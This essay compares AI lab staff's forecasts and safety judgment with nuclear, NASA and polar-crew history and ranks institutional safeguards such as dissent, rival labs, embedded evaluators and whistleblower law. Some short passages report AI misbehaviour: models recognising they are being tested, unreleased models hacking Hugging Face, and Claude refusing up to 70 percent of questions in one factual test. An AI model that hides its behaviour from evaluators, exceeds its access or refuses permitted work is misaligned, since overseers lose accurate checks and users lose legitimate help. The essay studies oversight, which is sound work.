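Superforecasters also made less accurate forecasts about AI than experts did in an earlier tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 percent.

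The comparison may make company leaders look like better forecasters than they are. Panel forecasters have to put numbers on set questions, whereas someone has to choose which of the leaders' public remarks count. Leaders can also help their predictions come true by spending more on computing. Most of the misses also have a single cause. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that forecasters did not know whether this would last. It did, so anyone who had expected the faster pace to continue was right about almost everything.

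Todd scored chief executives but not the researchers who work for them. Forecasts are available from one former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027* after leaving the company. In that scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Like the company leaders, Kokotajlo expected faster progress than occurred, though Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

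The PhD student's doubt that AI can have original ideas has not held up well in mathematics. Todd had also expected AI to be better at solving problems with known answers than at having new insights, and gave it a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. It is still unclear whether AI can run AI research without people.

### Why accuracy about progress is not enough

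People who foresaw AI progress may still be wrong about its danger. In the Castle Bravo test, the designers were right that their new kind of bomb would work, but the planners badly misjudged where its fallout would go.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who does not work at OpenAI or Anthropic, accepts that lab insiders have been "right again and again" about capabilities, but does not think their record makes their next forecast right. Many of them now expect AI to improve itself at an ever faster rate. Lambert thinks human bottlenecks, such as deciding how to divide an organization's resources, will slow this down. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks people should debate the chance of disasters such as AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

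Lambert also writes that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, operate with a "religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. He bases this on his own encounters and on friends elsewhere who agree with him, so he may be in a like-minded group too. Todd's scoring suggests that, on the speed of progress, the view Lambert calls distorted was closer to the truth.

Once 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had answers, the institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero. The questions covered subjects such as carbon capture as well as AI, so accuracy about AI alone might be a better guide.

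An estimate of danger combines a judgment about how fast AI will improve with a judgment about what would happen if it did:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

The vertical bar means "given". Some plausible values come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 10 percent if progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow.

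If the risk is 10 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent with slow progress, ignoring speeds in between, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance should estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. Someone who thinks it has an 80 percent chance should estimate 8.4 percent. Better foresight about progress would therefore justify roughly doubling the estimate. To judge what rapid progress leads to, they would still need to know whether researchers will learn to control the systems and how governments will respond. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything so deadly could happen. Lab staff know more than outsiders about the state of control methods, but they have no special insight into governments.

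One insider's estimate is much higher than the survey's. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Even assuming rapid progress, the survey's median expert gave a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a 5 percent chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that most people might survive.

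Hubinger is less unusual among AI researchers in general. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 38 to 51 percent of published researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though the questions set no ten-year limit. Outside opinion varies so much with the question and the sample that it is a poor standard for judging lab staff.

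### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention than earlier ones. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke outside its headquarters to protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

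David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a lab employee's judgment might go wrong. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026.

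Zarkesh joined Anthropic partly out of a belief that the world would be safer if the people building advanced AI understood its risks. But if Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors, keeping it ahead seems good, and compromising on safety to do so becomes easier. According to Zarkesh, the company at first doubted whether it should work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

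Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's strategy of racing gives its staff a reason to distrust competitors, since a kinder view of OpenAI would make the racing harder to defend. People who see themselves as altruists also find it very uncomfortable to ask whether their work does harm. Zarkesh had doubts while working at Anthropic, but came to appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" only after leaving.

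Biopreparat's staff justified their work in much the same way, by pointing to supposed American cheating that they could not check. But Anthropic's staff can meet people from OpenAI whenever they like, and some used to work there, so isolation cannot fully explain why they still have a low opinion of their rivals.

Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic for a time from late 2022, reaches a similar conclusion in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026). He argues that people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power, as long as it does not make them look bad, even to themselves, or at least no worse than OpenAI's chief executive. If he is right, standards would fall whenever that executive's conduct did, possibly without anyone noticing. But he is guessing at other people's motives, and in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) he warns that he had a junior role for a short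 time and remembers the emotional moments best.

### Those who stayed

Hubinger gave his extinction estimate in a public reply to Coxon, and began by saying Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development.

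Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less direct. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic So8res (2026) complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei that September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly meant Anthropic.

Coxon and Hubinger appear to disagree more about what to do than about the danger. Many outsiders who share their fears have also turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was trying to make AI companies compete on safety. A better estimate of the risk would not settle the moral question of whether it is right to build something so dangerous because others would do it worse.

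### Drift or open disagreement?

Anthropic's staff may have drifted morally in a way that people can see only once they leave. Zarkesh's letter supports this reading and resembles Andrei Sakharov's later admission that he had built an illusory world to justify himself. Each change in Anthropic's strategy seems to have made the next one easier to accept, much as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged O-rings.

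But Anthropic announced some of these changes and gave reasons for them, and changing one's mind for reasons is not drift. The motivated reasoning Zarkesh describes is closer to drift, because the person does not notice it. Leaving may also affect judgment. In the three months after quitting, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Zarkesh may have absorbed their outlook, much as the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson lost his nightmares about nuclear war by living among weapons designers.

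A company's standards can also change if it hires people who care less about safety, even when no employee's views change. Nolan reports that Anthropic began as a group of researchers and now has more than 5,000 employees. Former employees said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Alternatively, Anthropic may tolerate disagreement that groupthink would suppress. Hubinger and Marks published their doubts and, as far as their posts show, kept their jobs. Kennedy's advisers, by contrast, did not raise their doubts about the Bay of Pigs in meetings, and Joseph Rotblat's colleagues did not know why he had left Los Alamos.

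This evidence is weaker than it looks, because saying that AI is dangerous is normal at Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article, reports that Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". An employee who gives a high estimate of the risk may be agreeing with Amodei. A better test is whether staff can question the decision to race. Hubinger's remark that the company has no plan and the July letter both come close to this, but neither includes a call for Anthropic to stop.

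Zarkesh reports that Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that might make it fall behind, but also credits the company with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. A group that could not question its strategy would be unlikely to do this. The most likely explanation is that the staff argue freely about the danger but find it much harder to question whether their company should be the one to build the technology.

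People who leave AI labs are not a representative sample of staff, so their accounts cannot show how common either pattern is. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. Those who leave for better pay or a quieter life rarely publish open letters, and the press spreads the most alarming letters. Mrinank Sharma writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he did not expect a resignation letter to spread as widely as it did.

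People who stay are also a selected group, since they can at least tolerate the work. If the most worried employees follow the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's October advice to quit, the remaining staff will probably agree with each other more, and their average estimate of the risk could fall without anyone changing their mind. To distinguish this from gradual changes in employees' views, a researcher would have to ask the same employees the same questions when they join, while they work there and after they leave, including those who leave quietly.

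## Which safeguards held up

Staff who argue freely about danger may still change nothing, because an objection has no effect unless decision-makers hear it and take it seriously. Governments, laboratories and companies have tried several ways to make that happen. Controlled experiments support two of them, and case histories support the others. Case histories show how a safeguard worked under real pressure but not what would have happened without it.

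| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dissent inside the group, genuine or assigned | Several experiments | Improves decisions, and genuine dissent works better |
| 2 | Accountability | Several experiments | Helps or backfires, depending on who is asking and when |
| 3 | A rival laboratory | Decades of use and one expert assessment | Good for technical questions, poor where both laboratories have the same interest |
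| 4 | Outside advisers and evaluators | Well-documented cases | Independent judgment, which leaders can overrule or partly hide |
| 5 | Formal channels for disagreement | A few documented cases | Objections go on record but rarely change the decision |
| 6 | Crew selection, training and contact with home | Long records of health and mood | Protects people, with an unknown effect on judgment |
| 7 | Whistleblower law and resignation | New laws and individual cases | Can draw attention, with little known effect on decisions |

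The ranking reflects the strength of the evidence, so a safeguard near the bottom could still turn out to be valuable.

### Genuine and assigned dissent

Janis advised leaders to assign a devil's advocate at every meeting to argue against the favored plan. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy assigned his brother Robert and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen to attack weak arguments from any side. In Asch's experiment, a single dissenter removed most of the pressure to conform, which suggests why this might work.

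Leaders can also draw out existing dissent. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1952 experiment by the psychologists Maier and Solem with groups in which only one member had the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76 percent of the groups got it right, compared with 36 percent when the leader was inactive. Rank can undo this, however. In a 1959 study of Navy crews, groups were less likely to accept a correct answer from a junior member than from a senior one.

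Assigned critics help too. David Schweiger and his colleagues found in 1986 that groups of business students with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that looked for consensus. The consensus groups were more satisfied with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which may be why few organizations keep using devil's advocates.

In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups that heard someone they knew to be playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of the several kinds of devil's advocate the researchers tested, including one who really held the view being argued. People who heard a devil's advocate also tended to think up new arguments for what they already believed.

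In the Johnson administration, George Ball, an undersecretary of state, opposed the escalation in Vietnam, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official doubter. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House at the time, wrote in 1968 that they regularly invited Ball to make his case. Ball felt that he had done his duty, the others felt that they had heard the other side, and the escalation went on. Ball was sincere, but his colleagues could discount his dissent because they treated it as his role.

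AI labs have also assigned dissenters. In 2024, Anthropic set up a team under Evan Hubinger to look for flaws in its own safety methods and tests. He has said publicly that the company has no plan for aligning far more capable AI, which suggests that his dissent is genuine as well as assigned. Nemeth's results favor genuine dissent. The danger is that his colleagues come to discount his warnings, as Johnson's advisers discounted Ball's.

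More dissent does not always improve decisions. Kelman and colleagues interviewed 20 heads of American government agencies, ten nominated by experts as outstanding and ten picked at random. Both groups described seeking out diverse views to much the same extent, but the outstanding executives put more value on being decisive. The researchers concluded that government may suffer from "paralysis by analysis" at least as much as from groupthink. But they relied on the executives' own accounts, and they attributed the executives' careful habits partly to the "fishbowl" of public scrutiny in which American agencies work, which secret laboratories lack.

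### Having to answer for a decision

In a 1991 experiment, Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld found that groups they held accountable took fewer risks. Taking fewer risks is not always better judgment, because a group that fears blame may turn down a risk worth taking. But more caution would often be an improvement in a laboratory under pressure to move fast.

Accountability makes people think harder under some conditions. In a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who knew the opinions of the person they would answer to moved toward those opinions. People who did not know them considered more sides of the question. Those who had already committed themselves to a position concentrated on defending it. In a 1999 review, Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner concluded that accountability works best when people learn of it before they make up their minds, and when their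 audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has no known preference.

Staff in a closed research organization usually answer to a director whose wishes they know, which leads to the anticipatory compliance 't Hart described. Secrecy also keeps out informed outsiders who might ask unexpected questions. Accountability can add to the stress that Janis thought made groups seek agreement, and the cohesive groups in Turner's experiment made poor decisions under threat.

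Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders review parts of them. One reviewer is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. After Anthropic published another risk report in August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

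METR is the kind of informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend. But its second review appeared on November 5, more than two months after the report and almost four months after the date it covered. By then Anthropic had taken a public position, and people in that situation tend to defend it. A review would be more likely to change the company's thinking if it came before the company decided what to do with a model.

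### A rival laboratory

Livermore was founded partly because Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was too slow to develop a hydrogen bomb. Since 1952 the two laboratories have competed to design weapons and reviewed each other's work. Reviewers from one laboratory study the other's data, run their own calculations and question the designers. These reviews became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Each year the laboratories' directors report on the safety and reliability of their warheads, and experts from the rival laboratory examine the evidence.

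Outsiders who know enough to criticize secret work usually lack permission to see it. Review by a rival organization avoids this problem because the rival's scientists have the clearances, the expertise, and a motive to find mistakes.

At the request of Congress, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed peer review and design competition at the nuclear weapons laboratories in 2015. It judged the peer review to be sound but thought the competition had become too weak. The committee recommended design contests in which the laboratories would build and test non-nuclear prototypes, because paper studies do not exercise all of a designer's skills. It relied on expert judgment rather than a count of the errors that rivals had caught, so its assessment is better evidence of specialists' trust in the system than of how many errors the system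 prevents.

The laboratories have sometimes reached conclusions that did not suit them. In 2006, after both had studied how plutonium ages, the government announced that most of the plutonium cores in American weapons would last at least 85 years, far longer than earlier estimates. JASON, an independent panel of scientists, reviewed the work and thought most types of core would last a century. These findings weakened the case for a large new plutonium factory.

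A rival laboratory is a much weaker safeguard when both laboratories want the same thing. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter was considering a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, went to see him together and argued that the weapons could not be kept reliable without testing. Agnew later said they had changed Carter's mind. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, and two other veterans of weapons work no longer had a laboratory's budget to protect, and they wrote to tell Carter that the weapons could be kept reliable without testing.

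In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company reported faults that its rival had a commercial reason to play down. But the tests covered models already on the market, whereas insiders in 2026 worry mainly about unreleased ones. The labs also share an interest in being allowed to continue their work, much as the weapons laboratories shared an interest in continuing weapons tests.

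### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that succeeded the Manhattan Project, then had to decide whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The design under discussion was known as the Super. In a memorandum to Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that such a bomb could destroy 100 square miles or more. They conceded that they could not settle the question alone.

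The Atomic Energy Commission asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight members met on October 29 and 30, 1949, and heard from a senior State Department official, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commission's intelligence staff. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed a crash program (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

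In 1949, six members of the General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to set an example by limiting how destructive war could become. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Four years earlier, Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended using the atomic bomb on Japan. This time they had no deadline and did not work for the organization they were advising, and they made a moral argument in an official document.

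The committee had weaknesses of its own. Its ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden during the meeting. At a 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had not known Seaborg's opinion. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's lawyer then produced a letter that Seaborg had sent to Oppenheimer two weeks before the meeting, reluctantly leaning toward going ahead. If the other members never saw the letter, their unanimity was partly an illusion, and Oppenheimer had acted, perhaps through forgetfulness, as what Janis would call a mindguard.

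Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, argued the other side that November in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He had talked to military experts, who thought the weapon might be critically useful against a large enemy force. He also noted that some of the same scientists had told the government in 1945 that fusion was among the most important subjects to study. The commissioners split three to two against a crash program. Truman overruled the majority on January 31, 1950, and announced that work would continue.

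In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints his explanation from the hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by 1951. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* gives more weight to his belief that the Soviets were bound to build a hydrogen bomb.

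Oppenheimer's remark is troubling because it suggests that the committee's moral objection depended on its technical doubts. Once the technical problem became attractive, the objection no longer carried much weight, at least for him. Fermi's objection had not depended on whether the bomb would work, but he too went to Los Alamos in 1950 to help with the calculations.

Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later called the advisers' opposition basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He argued that the United States already had very powerful fission bombs and could have safely waited for the Soviets to test a true hydrogen bomb. Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet bomb, partly disagreed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway and taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both men could be right, since waiting might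 have been safe for the United States without persuading the Soviet Union to stop.

The government punished the chief adviser, Oppenheimer, for his advice. The charges against him in 1954 included a lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, and he lost his clearance. According to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the council of the American Physical Society warned that other advisers might now give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". An advisory committee can escape the pressures inside a laboratory but still face pressure from the government that appoints it.

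### Evaluators inside the labs

At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to the General Advisory Committee is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, some risks depend on how the company monitors its models, and models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, has an interest in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the hacking of Hugging Face by unreleased models supports the argument.

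In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions, talk to staff and look for "blind spots". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying its own examiner and has admitted that pooled or government money would be better.

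Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

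The first major result of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup.

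Without METR, outsiders would have had to take Anthropic's word for how fast it was moving. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but have to trust METR about the reasons for them. This is still an improvement on the General Advisory Committee's report, which stayed secret for about a quarter of a century.

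Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have shown whether the company's priorities matched its statements. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. Its effort was also small, equal to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly one evaluator for every 2,000 employees at a company of more than 5,000.

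Long contact may wear down an evaluator's independence. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about why they had missed the financial crisis. Many described a reluctance to challenge the banks, and one recalled seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. During METR's assessment, one member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Gusterson's experience at Livermore suggests that evaluators could also absorb their hosts' outlook without a job offer.

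It is also unclear whether anyone has to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. The advisers in 1949 had access, resources and a president's attention, and he still overruled them.

### Channels for disagreement

Some organizations give every employee a formal way to object. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The panel that reviews it includes someone the employee suggested. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal.

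Michael Peck, who had been the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost his appeal in 2014. His was only the second opinion the commission numbered for 2013. A small number could mean the staff mostly agree, or that few think filing is worth the trouble. In 2016, seven of the commission's engineers used a procedure meant for the public to petition it about a flaw in plants' electrical systems, which suggests they did not expect the internal route to be enough.

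NASA gives certain officials the power to object. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that engineers asked three times for images of the damaged wing and that managers did not obtain them. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget, to control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. Engineers and safety officials would then no longer depend on managers whose schedules they might delay.

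The new arrangement was tested in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because further delay would put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show that Griffin was right, because Challenger had also survived earlier flights with damaged joints. Unlike the engineers who objected before Challenger's last launch, however, Scolese and O'Connor had a vote, and the administrator had to overrule them openly.

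Formal channels may still harm the people who use them. Kelman and colleagues cite a 2012 laboratory study in which superiors lowered the performance ratings of subordinates who gave them correct information that contradicted their views. In a 2024 open letter, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent body. A later California law requires the largest developers to provide anonymous internal channels and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. This is weaker than what the employees asked for because no outside body has to judge the concern.

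### Choosing and training a crew

The US Navy began screening Antarctic crews psychologically in the 1950s, after one man at an early station became psychotic and his companions had to keep him confined through the winter. Screening is good at excluding people who are likely to break down, but much less useful for predicting who will do well, partly because a crew's success depends on how its members fit together. For example, no test could have predicted which organizer of social events at the South Pole station would withdraw at midwinter.

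Training does not guarantee good judgment. Several members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team, despite their training, secretly left for a dangerous volcano. Contact with home relieves loneliness, but headquarters can correct a crew only after the crew reports its problems, and the simulated crews in Moscow reported fewer problems as time went on. The evidence that station practices work is therefore strongest for health and weakest for decisions.

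AI labs also choose their staff carefully, though for a different purpose. A lab that hires people for their commitment to its mission may get a stable, hardworking group that rarely questions the mission. Its employees can go home every evening, so they have more contact with outsiders than polar crews do, but they still can't discuss unreleased models at home.

### Whistleblower law

Laws can protect people who take a concern outside the organization. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe the company poses a substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A company may not make them sign a contract that prevents such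 reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any such risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries give officials some information about models the public has never heard of, though the companies do the assessing. The law does not specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and it may not cover an engineer with no responsibility for safety.

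Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to violations of its AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as staff, and it protects people who go public if official channels have failed or if the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only violations of specified laws, and a lab can be dangerous without breaking any of them. It also doesn't override the rules on classified information, so it would offer much less help to staff in the kind of secured national project that Belfield and others propose.

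Both protections are too new to have a track record. They would have made little difference to Rotblat, who saw no law being broken, but they might have helped the OpenAI staff who stayed quiet before 2024 so they could keep their shares.

### Leaving or staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He rejected the argument that a company must win the race because only it would behave well. He also quoted Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and put their heads down.

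Bengio admitted that he had once used "motivated reasoning" to play down colleagues' warnings so he could continue work he loved. He was a university professor at the time and published freely, so a person does not need to be isolated to reason this way. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and told his readers that it needed people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

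The main objection to leaving is that it removes dissenters from where decisions are made. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the members who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most active critics. Bengio conceded part of this, writing that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Sunstein's work on polarization also suggests that a group tends to become more extreme when it loses its doubters.

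Asch's experiment suggests that the first dissenter matters most, so a team may lose far more when its only open doubter leaves than when one of ten does. A doubter who stays but keeps quiet provides none of the benefit of dissent and still helps the company build the technology.

The historical record gives some support to both staying and leaving. Sakharov stayed at the Installation and helped bring about the 1963 test treaty, but he also built the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman of the General Advisory Committee after Truman overruled it. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, an essay on the 1954 hearing, the commission's chairman refused, and Oppenheimer continued to advise on a program he had opposed. Staying gave him little influence over that program and did not save him from punishment. Leaving seems to work as a protest only when the person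 who leaves can explain why. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on Los Alamos, since he could not tell anyone the reason, while Coxon could speak freely and drew worldwide attention.

Joe Benton (2026) explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that he was joining METR. Former insiders know where to look and which answers to doubt, so moves like his could make outside evaluation much better. But evaluators also depend on people who stay. METR learned much of what it knows about Anthropic by interviewing its staff, and would have fewer candid people to interview if everyone who shared Benton's worries left.
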